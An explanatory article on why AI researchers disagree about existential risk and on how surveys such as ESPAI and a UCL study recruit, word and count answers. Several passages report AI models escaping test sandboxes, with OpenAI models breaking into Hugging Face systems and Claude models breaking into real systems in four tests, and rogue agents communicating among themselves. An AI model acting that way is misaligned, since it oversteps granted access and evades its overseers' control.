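# Expert Disagreement about AI Risk and How to Ask Researchers for Their Views

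## What AI researchers disagree about

AI researchers disagree about whether the systems they build could cause a disaster for all of humanity. Some put the chance at one in ten or more. Others think the idea is science fiction and that repeating it is itself harmful. Both camps include people who helped invent the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for the same line of work, but LeCun now thinks the other two's worries are unfounded.

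The danger they argue about is usually called existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. A world in which people survive but no longer decide anything important would count. "P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Researchers share these numbers on social media, journalists collect them, and survey teams try to gather them more carefully. Elicitation means drawing out a person's judgement by a planned procedure, often as a probability. The procedure matters because nobody can observe an opinion directly, only the answer a person gave to a particular asker and a particular wording.

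### The main positions

Hinton, a Nobel laureate, is the best-known proponent of the view that catastrophe is a real possibility. He estimates a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity within the next few decades. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called that figure unscientific. In *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Constantin (2026) reports Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Hinton is concerned partly because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. He also thinks events support his view, saying that rogue agents have learned to communicate among themselves, an idea most people recently considered fantasy. Bengio holds a similar view. In October 2026 the two joined about 400 scientists in an open letter calling for an international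 body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking.

The argument inside the companies is more technical. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, on alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour and apparent aims match what people want. He puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) gives his reasons. He thinks that present models pose little risk, but that AI systems that improve themselves could become superintelligent, or far more capable than humans, and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning such a system.

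LeCun isn't worried "at all" about extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). His main reason concerns large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which learn mostly by predicting the next word. In a September 2026 lecture covered in Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026), he called them very limited and not a viable path to an intelligence like ours. His disagreement with Hubinger therefore starts with whether the present technology leads anywhere dangerous. His second reason, given in Seoul in October and reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), is that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and rule. He also said there that current AI mostly replays knowledge people have already built up, except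 in mathematics and software. Software is a large exception, because Hubinger's worry involves AI systems that program well and so can help to build the next ones.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, see AI as "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to be large but slow, because a capability developed in a laboratory changes the world only once organisations adopt it, and adoption takes decades. In that time, they argue, people can adapt and keep control by fairly ordinary means. Unlike LeCun's main argument, much of this one would still hold if AI systems became much more capable.

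Others put present harms first, including Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models. Marcus (2026) writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI already does harm and that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI and sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 10.6 per cent named malicious use, 9.9 per cent misuse, 8.8 per cent misinformation and only 3.4 per cent existential risk. In her reading, researchers tended to see today's AI as normal technology and to worry about who uses it and how.

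Karanam presents the result as a corrective to headlines about extinction. It shows researchers' priorities well, but it is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is, because a researcher who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance may still worry more about fake videos at the next election. The team also counted "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent) and human disempowerment (1.0 per cent) separately from existential risk, although a permanent loss of control falls under the definition given above. Because one answer could fall into several categories, the three together account for at most 8.4 per cent, which is still a small minority. Surveys in which researchers give a probability outright leave a different impression, with medians mostly between 5 and 10 per cent, depending on the wording.

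### What the public figures refer to

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger gave his figure in reply. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (how people can supervise AI systems whose output they cannot easily check), added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

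In the same week, Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Christiano is a former OpenAI researcher who originated the method of training chatbots on human feedback, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. That month he put the risk at 15 per cent over three years. In November, he told an audience in Toronto that the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even if the laboratories build as fast as they can (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026, *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque*). Hinton, who had organised the lectures, said that Christiano thought a takeover could happen within 18 months, and that he would pass the warning on to government leaders.

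On the other side, LeCun kept to his view through September and October. Huang, an executive rather than a researcher, has insisted that there is virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030 (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026).

Three of the estimates from worried researchers fall between 10 and 20 per cent, but they cover different periods, so the yearly risks they imply are much further apart. If the risk is the same every year, a probability p over n years implies a yearly risk of 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n). The last column of the table applies this formula.

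| Who and when | Figure | Event | Period | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years | 0.35–0.74% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 1% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | 15% | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | 5.3% |

Christiano's yearly risk works out to seven to fifteen times Hinton's. The exact ratio is unreliable because none of these men has claimed that the risk is constant from year to year, Hinton's figure is almost two years older, and Christiano is estimating the chance of a broader event, since a loss of control need not kill anyone. Christiano's own two figures differ because the coin flip applies only if the laboratories go as fast as they can, so he may not have changed his mind between September and November.

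### Why people with similar evidence differ

Jeryl Mumpower and Thomas Stewart examined expert disagreement in general in *Expert Judgement and Expert Disagreement* (1996). They concluded that even competent, honest and disinterested experts disagree because of how human judgement works. They found incompetence, venality and ideology, which onlookers tend to suspect, inadequate as explanations. They drew attention to whether experts define the problem the same way, have the same information, and use the same principles to combine it.

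In 2026, people arguing about AI largely used the old explanations for why they disagreed. Huang said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton suggested that Nvidia had a commercial interest in rapid AI development. LeCun blamed effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". Any of these charges might be true, but they don't explain why two careful people with no commercial interest in AI would still disagree.

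Experts disagree partly because they define terms differently. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked whether AI could bring about an "existential catastrophe". Most took the phrase in the philosopher Toby Ord's sense, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which requires neither extinction nor a single dramatic event. Some talked about a takeover by AI, others about permanent damage to society. All of them already took the risk at least somewhat seriously, so a more mixed group would probably interpret the phrase in more varied ways. Specifying the event, the period and the conditions in the question can remove most of these differences in interpretation, but not all of them. McLean also gave his interviewees a definition of human-level AI, and they often called it a bad one and answered a question they liked better.

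Unequal access to information is harder to address. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* describes an August 2026 assessment in which Anthropic judged certain catastrophic risks from its models to be low, but said that it was "less confident" than before and saw early signs of a possible acceleration. Outsiders get that summary, while some employees presumably see the evidence behind it. Coxon had also heard what colleagues say in private, and Marcus, who rejects his conclusion, accepts him as a credible source on what people in those companies think. A survey team can close part of the gap by giving every respondent the same briefing, but it can't include information that companies keep private.

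People who accept the same facts still fit them into different causal models, or accounts of what leads to what. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Hall describes competing interpretations of the break-in in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. The incident was one of the things that moved Coxon to speak out. Artem Dinaburg, of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, classes such events as security incidents, for which better security practice may be the more attainable remedy. LeCun says more bluntly that the agents did what people had asked and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments for testing, were badly designed.

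In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems in three tests, and attributed this more to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

No wording will make these people share a model. A good question can find the place where their models part, though. One could ask LeCun and Coxon whether, if the sandbox had been sound, they would expect a much more capable model to stay inside it. (A survey by Severin Field suggests that the division is a general one, between researchers who think of AI as a controllable tool and those who think of it as an agent that may escape control.)

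Different starting probabilities are a less visible source of disagreement. Suppose two researchers agree that an incident like the one at Hugging Face is three times as likely in a world heading for loss of control as in a world that isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, each should multiply their odds by three. The one who began at 1 in 1,000 ends at about 0.3 per cent, and the one who began at 1 in 10 ends at 25 per cent. Although they weighed the evidence identically, the gap between them has grown from about 10 percentage points to about 25.

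Huang and Hinton differ in roughly this way. Huang sees no research behind the 10 per cent estimate and considers the risk close to nil. Hinton answers that nobody can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed, so he considers Huang's confidence unfounded. Research on expert judgement gives little support to either position. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude that experts often make invalid probability judgements when they lack background data or feedback on outcomes. Forecasters of human extinction have no past cases to draw on and could not learn from the outcome if it happened. Some researchers may have no settled estimate until someone asks for one. A questionnaire can reveal researchers' starting points but can't establish which one is right.

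Questions about what anyone should do involve values as well as predictions. Coxon and Marks both say publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon resigned and urged researchers at the laboratories to call for different conditions. Marks stays at Anthropic because, he writes, he hopes his safety research will make the worst outcomes less likely. They may disagree partly about how much good a person can do from inside, and they also seem to disagree about what it is acceptable to take part in. They might still give the same p(doom). Questions such as "how worried are you?" or "should the laboratories slow down?" mix probability with values. Asking about each separately distinguishes the two but does not resolve disagreements about values.

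People on different sides of the debate question each other's incentives. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said that some of the warnings could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI approach stock-market listings. LeCun also has a stake, because he runs a company, AMI Labs, whose approach competes with language models. Coxon describes the opposite of what Hall suspects, saying that senior people tone down their fears for the press. Since people have interests behind nearly every position, pointing them out does little to settle the disagreement. An anonymous questionnaire makes it easier to answer frankly, but it doesn't correct for interests that have shaped what people sincerely believe.

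### Asking in order to measure, and asking in order to persuade

People who approach AI researchers about risk usually want either to measure what researchers think or to do outreach, which means getting researchers to engage with the arguments in the hope that some will change their minds or their work. Many projects have both goals, which interfere with each other.

If a questionnaire opens with a page about the Hugging Face break-in and then asks for a p(doom), each answer mixes the opinion the person already had with the effect of the page, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. A team could show the page to a randomly chosen half of the sample and compare the halves. The half without the page would provide the measurement of opinion, and the comparison would measure the effect of the page. If everyone sees the page, the survey has no baseline, and sceptics have another reason to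 ignore the result. LeCun already says that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push".

Disguising a lecture as a survey also misleads the researchers who agree to take part. They expect someone to record their views, and once misled, they may well refuse the next request, even from a team that only wants to know what they think. Political pollsters call campaigning disguised as a survey a "push poll," and their professional bodies condemn it.

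Measurement also depends on respondents being candid, while outreach depends on their being receptive, meaning willing to hear and fairly weigh a view they do not hold. Both are put at risk by pointed questions, which presuppose a disputed claim, imply blame, or press for a commitment the person has not offered. For example, Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". That is fair enough as a public appeal, but in a questionnaire the answers would mostly reflect how people respond to an accusation.

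Whether a question is loaded depends partly on who hears it. McLean asked his interviewees to imagine a world in which an existential catastrophe would have happened without the AI safety community's efforts, and to say what that community had done to prevent it. Safety researchers could treat this as an ordinary planning exercise, but LeCun would have to grant a premise he denies before he could answer. Even the London team's question, "What worries you most about AI?", presupposes that something does, and 1.4 per cent of respondents answered that nothing did.

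A project can still serve both aims if it asks researchers for their views first and presents arguments only afterwards. To be honest with researchers, the organisers then have to mention the arguments in the invitation, which may change who accepts.

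## Who is invited and who answers

A team that surveys AI researchers has to choose whom to invite, and most of those invited will not reply. If the people who reply hold different opinions from those who don't, the results will have an error called non-response bias. Critics suspect a good deal of it in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. ESPAI is the source of the headlines about a 5 per cent chance of extinction. AI Impacts has published a lot about how it recruited people, so outsiders can use arithmetic to check part of the critics' suspicion.

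### Making the list

There is no register of AI researchers, so for the 2023 round AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before in any of six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Katja Grace (2025), who leads the project, explains the choice in *FAQ*. Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the most prestigious, AAAI and IJCAI rank a little lower but cover more kinds of AI, and the journal is the leading one in the field. Because the team writes to every author on a fixed list, it also doesn't have to judge who counts as an expert, and enthusiasts can't pass the survey around among friends.

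The 2022 round covered only NeurIPS and ICML. Authors from those two conferences made up 58 per cent of the 2023 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that these respondents' opinions were very similar to those of the full sample, so including more venues changed the results little.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, thinks the survey's list of venues is still too narrow. She told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the list leaves out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. Both are much smaller than NeurIPS, so including them would probably not change a median. But without them, a survey presented as the views of AI researchers leaves out some who study AI's effects on society and are among the most likely to object to its questions.

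The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks the 2024 round probably also under-represents researchers at the frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Hubinger, Marks and Coxon all come from that group. If Marks is right that senior staff there are more worried than junior staff, under-representing them would make the survey understate concern.

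The University College London team invited a wider group of researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). They took 43,325 articles from four AI-related categories on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or instead of journal publication. From these they found 165,226 authors and wrote to 99,516 of them, chosen at random. This method reaches people in companies and government who never submit to NeurIPS, as well as people from other sciences who only use AI tools. The two surveys therefore cover different populations, regardless of who chooses to answer.

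### Getting people to answer

In 2023, AI Impacts found email addresses for 20,066 of the researchers on its list, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so researchers who dismiss extinction risk would have roughly the same reason to open it as those who are preoccupied with it.

The team also first offered $50, or an equivalent donation, to 5 per cent of the addresses and nothing to another 5 per cent. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. The team estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes, so the payment came to nearly $190 an hour. Payment helps reduce bias because it gives people a reason to answer that is unrelated to their opinion of AI, although $50 presumably matters more to a doctoral student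 than to an engineer at a large company.

Recipients got an announcement before the invitation and at least four reminders after it, all within three weeks. In 2022, 8 to 9 per cent responded to the first invitations, and repeated reminders raised the response rate to about 17 per cent.

Vague wording does little good if people recognise the sender. Some evidence on this comes from 2022, when Grace tried to raise the response rate by sending out versions of the invitation with different logos and affiliations: the University of Oxford, its Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI Impacts, or none. The two institutes are well known for work on existential risk. Response rates were similar across logos. They varied across affiliations, but in no pattern that made sense, since Oxford alone did especially well and Oxford together with the Future of Humanity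 Institute did especially badly.

She says this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the email at the same time and favouring whatever seemed to work. Although the response rates were equal, a logo could still have changed which people answered. If the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's logo attracted fifty worried researchers and put off fifty sceptical ones, the rate would stay the same but the answers would shift. A better test would compare the answers under each logo.

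### What counts as a response

O'Donovan and colleagues sent two reminders, did not pay respondents, and reported a response rate of 7.6 per cent, based on the 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invitations. The rate falls to 5.3 per cent for the 5,318 who completed it and 4.3 per cent for the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed. The last figure is lower because the team excluded completed surveys without a "yes" on the consent form.

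Grace gives a response rate of 4 per cent for the London survey and 15 per cent for her own, ESPAI. The comparison is not quite fair, because her 15 per cent includes everyone who entered any answer. Counting only people who finished, the response rate among working addresses was 14.4 per cent for ESPAI and 5.3 per cent for the London survey. ESPAI's rate is still much higher, but by a factor of less than three rather than the nearly four you get from Grace's figures.

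| | ESPAI 2023 | ESPAI 2024 | UCL 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent | 20,066 | 19,874 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started | 3,270 | – | 7,595 |
| Gave at least one answer | 2,778 | 2,052 | – |
| Finished | 2,650 | – | 5,318 |
| Included in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 | 4,260 |

The 2024 round of ESPAI went out that December, and AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio reports 2,052 responses from 19,874 addresses, or 10 per cent, and says the team then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 responses. If mistaken invitations were as common among those who did not reply as among those who did, the response rate for the intended recipients is still about 10 per cent. Dividing 1,580 by 19,874 gives a misleading 8 per cent, because the 19,874 presumably include many people who were invited by mistake and never replied.

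AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes its survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time. That is hard to reconcile with the 2,778 respondents in AI Impacts' previous round, or with the 4,260 the London team had collected a few months earlier.

None of these response rates is shockingly low. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 per cent, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10 per cent. A somewhat higher response rate improves accuracy less than people tend to assume. The error from non-response in a survey average equals the share of people who did not answer, multiplied by the difference between the average answers of those who responded and those the others would have given. Suppose that difference is 10 percentage points. The error is then 8.5 points at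 a 15 per cent response rate and 9.6 points at 4.3 per cent. At rates this low, the error depends mostly on the size of the difference, which can't be worked out from the response rate.

### Do sharp questions drive people away?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the 2023 invitation after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required him to assume there would one day be machines that outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey but regretted it. He objected that it focused on extinction without specifying how it would happen, and he thought such vague notions distracted from more urgent problems.

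So the questions put off at least one eminent researcher, and they may have put off others. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey in 2023, 492 (15 per cent) left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction, so many of them probably left for other reasons. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end.

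Grace calculates that even if the people who dropped out or skipped questions after starting were exactly the least worried respondents, the medians on the extinction questions would stay at 5 per cent. Her calculation leaves out the 492. In 2023, 58 per cent of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance of at least 5 per cent. If all 492 had stayed and answered below 5, which is an extreme assumption, that share would fall to about 49 per cent and the median would drop only slightly, to just under 5.

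The 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though. In 2022 only 73 per cent of respondents finished, and the questions were nearly the same, so something else must explain the improvement. AI Impacts has experimented over the years with how much it pays, and a respondent who dislikes a questionnaire may well finish it for $50. Completion rates also don't measure the regret of a participant like Van Erven.

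This evidence suggests that sharp questions make only a few people quit when they see them and annoy an unknown number who continue. But it covers only people who got far enough to see the questions.

### The people who never opened it

In 2023, 15,189 people with working addresses never opened the survey. They were 82 per cent of everyone the invitation could have reached, and the dropout figures don't cover them. They didn't see the questions, so the questions can't have driven most of them away. They may have been busy, recognised the sender, or not cared to speculate about the future of AI.

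Mitchell was among those who did not answer. She told Scientific American that she doesn't generally respond to strangers who email her with more work, and guessed that the survey would attract junior people and people keen to be heard. She seems to be right about junior people. Grace and colleagues checked public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to answer as the average. People working in industry were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 per cent as common. These differences probably had little effect on the headline number, because seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were, and women were only about a tenth of the population.

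This kind of check covers public facts, such as a job or a citation count, but not opinions about AI risk, which are what matter here. Soon after the results of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) came out, a reader replied that researchers who aren't concerned may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently.

How much would that matter? Let *s* be the share of respondents who are concerned, and suppose that concerned people answer *r* times as often as everyone else. The true share of concerned people in the population is then

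s / (s + r(1 − s)).

In the 2024 round, about half the respondents gave the worst outcomes a chance of 10 per cent or more. If researchers with this view were as likely to answer as the others invited, about half of all those invited hold it. If they were twice as likely to answer, the share is about 33 per cent, and if they were three times as likely, it is about 25 per cent.

A ratio of 2 would be very hard to notice. With an overall response rate of 10 per cent, it means that 15 per cent of concerned researchers replied and 7.5 per cent of the others, so the great majority of both groups ignored the email. The 5 per cent median from 2023 is even more fragile, because the majority behind it was only 58 per cent and disappears once *r* exceeds 0.58/0.42, or about 1.4. Response rates differed by roughly this much between ordinary demographic groups, without any boycott.

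AI Impacts has some evidence that *r* is not so high. Only 10.3 per cent of the 2023 respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so people with a professional interest in the danger can't have made up much of the sample. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", which the survey defined as having it come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median was also 5 per cent. This is the best check available, and it rules out the idea that committed worriers produced the result.

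Some respondents had thought little about AI risk, but they still chose to respond, so their presence doesn't quite rule out selection bias. Researchers who have spent almost no time on the subject because they find it silly might also be the most likely to delete an email about the future of AI.

Grace included a link in the 2024 invitation where people could say why they didn't want to take part. Of the thousands who didn't respond to the survey, twelve used it. Two of the twelve said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. From this, Grace suggests that opinion might account for about 10 per cent of non-response, though she doubts it is that much. She adds that even 10 per cent would hardly matter, and this holds up. If a tenth of the 2023 non-respondents were objectors who would all have answered below 5 per cent, and the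 rest resembled the respondents, the share answering 5 per cent or more would drop from 58 per cent to 53. The estimate itself is weak, because almost none of the non-respondents used the link and the twelve who did may not be typical.

The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to answer, and those who did gave higher risk estimates than others, which would make the published figure slightly too low. A 2019 survey by a different team is less favourable to AI Impacts. It asked authors from NeurIPS and ICML about the same "extremely bad" outcome, got answers from 20 per cent of them, and found a median of 2 per cent. Its higher response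 rate may not explain the lower median, but a passing change of mood in the field is not an obvious explanation either, because ESPAI found 5 per cent in both 2016 and 2022.

Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50, which could narrow this down. If a payment of, say, $500 brought in three times as many researchers and they gave the same answers, *r* would have to be close to 1. If the median fell, the difference would give a first estimate of the bias.

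### Samples chosen for their views

Some surveys do not try to reach a cross-section of researchers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent. The lowest answer was 5 per cent, so no published answer was below the median in the 2023 ESPAI survey.

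The organisers acknowledged that the sample leans towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve attention. One critic said that invitations had depended partly on agreement with a particular cluster of ideas, and that the organisers had circulated essays arguing for some of those ideas before polling the guests. The organisers replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the essays. The survey is a useful record of what this community believes. It would mislead only someone who read "AI safety leaders" as "AI experts", much as a poll of cardiologists would mislead someone who took it to show how most doctors rank dangers to health.

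The safety leaders' answers also help test the suspicion about ESPAI. Suppose the 10.3 per cent of ESPAI respondents with a strong interest in the subject had averaged 34 per cent, as the summit guests did. The overall mean on the general extinction question in 2023 was 16.2 per cent, so the remaining respondents would have averaged about 14 per cent. Removing the strongly interested group would therefore lower the overall mean by about two points.

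Audiences select themselves even more strongly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that asked people who had come to hear about AI risk nearly the same question as ESPAI. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent. Much of the gap between the two surveys probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event, though the wording and the form of the answers also differed slightly, and two years of AI progress had passed since ESPAI's 2023 round.

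Interviewers usually recruit through people they know, which is also a form of selection. In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research filmed 22 current and former employees of the leading laboratories. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade openly calls the sample unrepresentative because it used its own contacts and members of safety teams are over-represented. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) tried to counter this kind of selection by asking early participants to recommend people who might disagree with them. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 agreed to be interviewed, about the same proportion as answered ESPAI in 2023.

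### Is it fair to hide the topic?

ESPAI invites researchers to answer questions about "the future of AI progress." This vague wording protects the sample from self-selection, but participants agree without being told that they will later be asked to estimate the chance of human extinction.

There is a reasonable defence of leaving extinction out of the invitation. The description is true, since most of the questions are about when AI will be able to do various things. Answering puts nobody in danger, the team promised to anonymise the results, and anyone could stop at any time. The invitation gave the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, so recipients could find out what the survey might cover. The ethics committee of the University of Bonn approved the project. Mentioning extinction would have allowed people to decide whether to take part based on their opinions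 about it, which would have made the results less useful to everyone, including sceptics.

The defence is weaker on two points. Respondents could skip every question except the one on the long-run effects of advanced AI, where the worst option reads "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". People who rejected the premise had to answer it anyway or leave, perhaps giving up the $50. Respondents also have no control over how others use their answers. People who agree to take a survey on AI progress have not obviously agreed to have their answers used in a headline about the end of humanity, even if the survey itself is harmless.

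AI Impacts could address both complaints with little effort. It could let people skip that question, and at the end it could show respondents the full list of questions, explain how it plans to publish the results, and let them withdraw their answers. The number who withdrew would also be worth reporting.

Vague invitations also become less useful with each survey. After four surveys and a great deal of press coverage, many researchers know what the invitation is for, as Dietterich evidently did, so a bland description may look evasive to them. The team could test whether vagueness still helps by telling a random half of the recipients that some questions concern catastrophic risk. If the two halves respond at similar rates and give similar answers, there is no reason left to be vague. If they differ, the difference measures how much knowing the topic affects who responds, which nobody knows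 at present.

### Funders and affiliations

The 2023 survey received funding from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and AI Impacts has also received funding from Effective Altruism Funds. All three funders have supported work on existential risk from AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the effective altruism movement, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the movement's focus on existential risk and its influence on the field's agenda.

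Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little to gain by pleasing anyone, and that much of the money goes to the respondents. She says it would be odd to pay $100,000 to reduce bias and then put the bias back in to satisfy whoever paid. That is a good answer to an accusation of cheating, but it doesn't address the milder worry that people who think extinction is the important question will, in good faith, fund and run surveys that ask about it.

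The London team (O'Donovan and colleagues) also takes a position, urging policymakers to deal with harms that already worry the public instead of speculating about future ones. It objects to ESPAI partly because an organisation focused on existential risk runs the survey. Readers who discount one survey because of its authors' views should discount the other for the same reason, or judge both by their recruitment methods and questions.

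AI Impacts preregistered the design of its 2023 survey and put the questions and anonymised answers online, so anyone who distrusts Open Philanthropy can rerun the analysis. The recruitment is harder to repeat. A team with different funders and different names on the invitation would have to write to the same list of researchers and see whether the same kind of people replied.

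## How the wording of a question changes the answer

The two surveys would have produced different headline results even if they had reached the same people, because they asked different questions. The London team asked researchers for their main worry, and only 3.4 per cent of the answers named existential risk. ESPAI asked for a probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 per cent in 2023 and, according to Portfolio, 10 per cent in 2024.

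Both results can be true. If every AI researcher gave the catastrophe a 10 per cent chance but worried more about fake videos, nobody in the London survey would name existential risk, and the ESPAI median would be 10 per cent. Conversely, someone who gives extinction a 1 per cent chance might still name it as their main worry, because nothing else on their list is as bad.

ESPAI's own respondents look a lot like this. The survey also asks how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2024, 83 per cent said that AI making false information easy to spread deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, while two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals got 46 and 43 per cent. So the sample behind the extinction headlines also ranked misinformation first. (These ratings have a problem of their own. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario might seem concerning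 because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.)

The same data could also have supported a sceptical headline. In 2023, ESPAI asked some respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55 per cent said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". The question doesn't specify which people or which risks, so a respondent could have been thinking of a member of the public who fears robots or of an AI researcher such as Geoffrey Hinton.

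### Sorting the answers to an open question

According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the team turned the London answers into percentages by sorting them into categories. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, and the team then refined these to 51 and sorted the rest. An answer could go into as many as three categories.

The 3.4 per cent figure therefore depends partly on how the team defined its categories. The answer "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" counted as existential risk, while an answer saying that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people) is coming and that we are not ready "in terms of safety" counted as safety. Existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment together reach at most 8.4 per cent. Advanced AI (2.0 per cent) and safety (1.6 per cent) could also contain worries about losing control, and including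 them raises the maximum to 12 per cent. If all five categories overlapped completely, the total would be 4 per cent.

The true figure is probably closer to the upper limit. Four other categories, on how people use or misuse AI, add up to 26.8 per cent, and the team reports that nearly 25 per cent of answers fell into at least one of them, so those categories overlapped little. If the overlap here is similar, the figure would be about 11 per cent. But counting all of "advanced AI" is generous, since the team's example of that category is someone who calls AGI "the most interesting one".

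Some catastrophes could also fall outside all five categories. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus would probably be counted under malicious use in the London study, while ESPAI's general question would include the same fear if the virus could end humanity. The published percentages don't show how many such answers there were. Still, regrouping the answers doesn't overturn the finding that most researchers' top worry is something else.

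### Four questions about the worst outcome

ESPAI asks everyone two questions about the worst outcomes. In the first, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, and divide 100 per cent among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". At the end of the survey, each respondent gets one of three versions of a more direct question, chosen at random. All three ask about extinction or similar disempowerment. One asks about future AI advances in general, another about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third repeats the general version but adds a limit of 100 years. These were the answers in 2023:

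| Event | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

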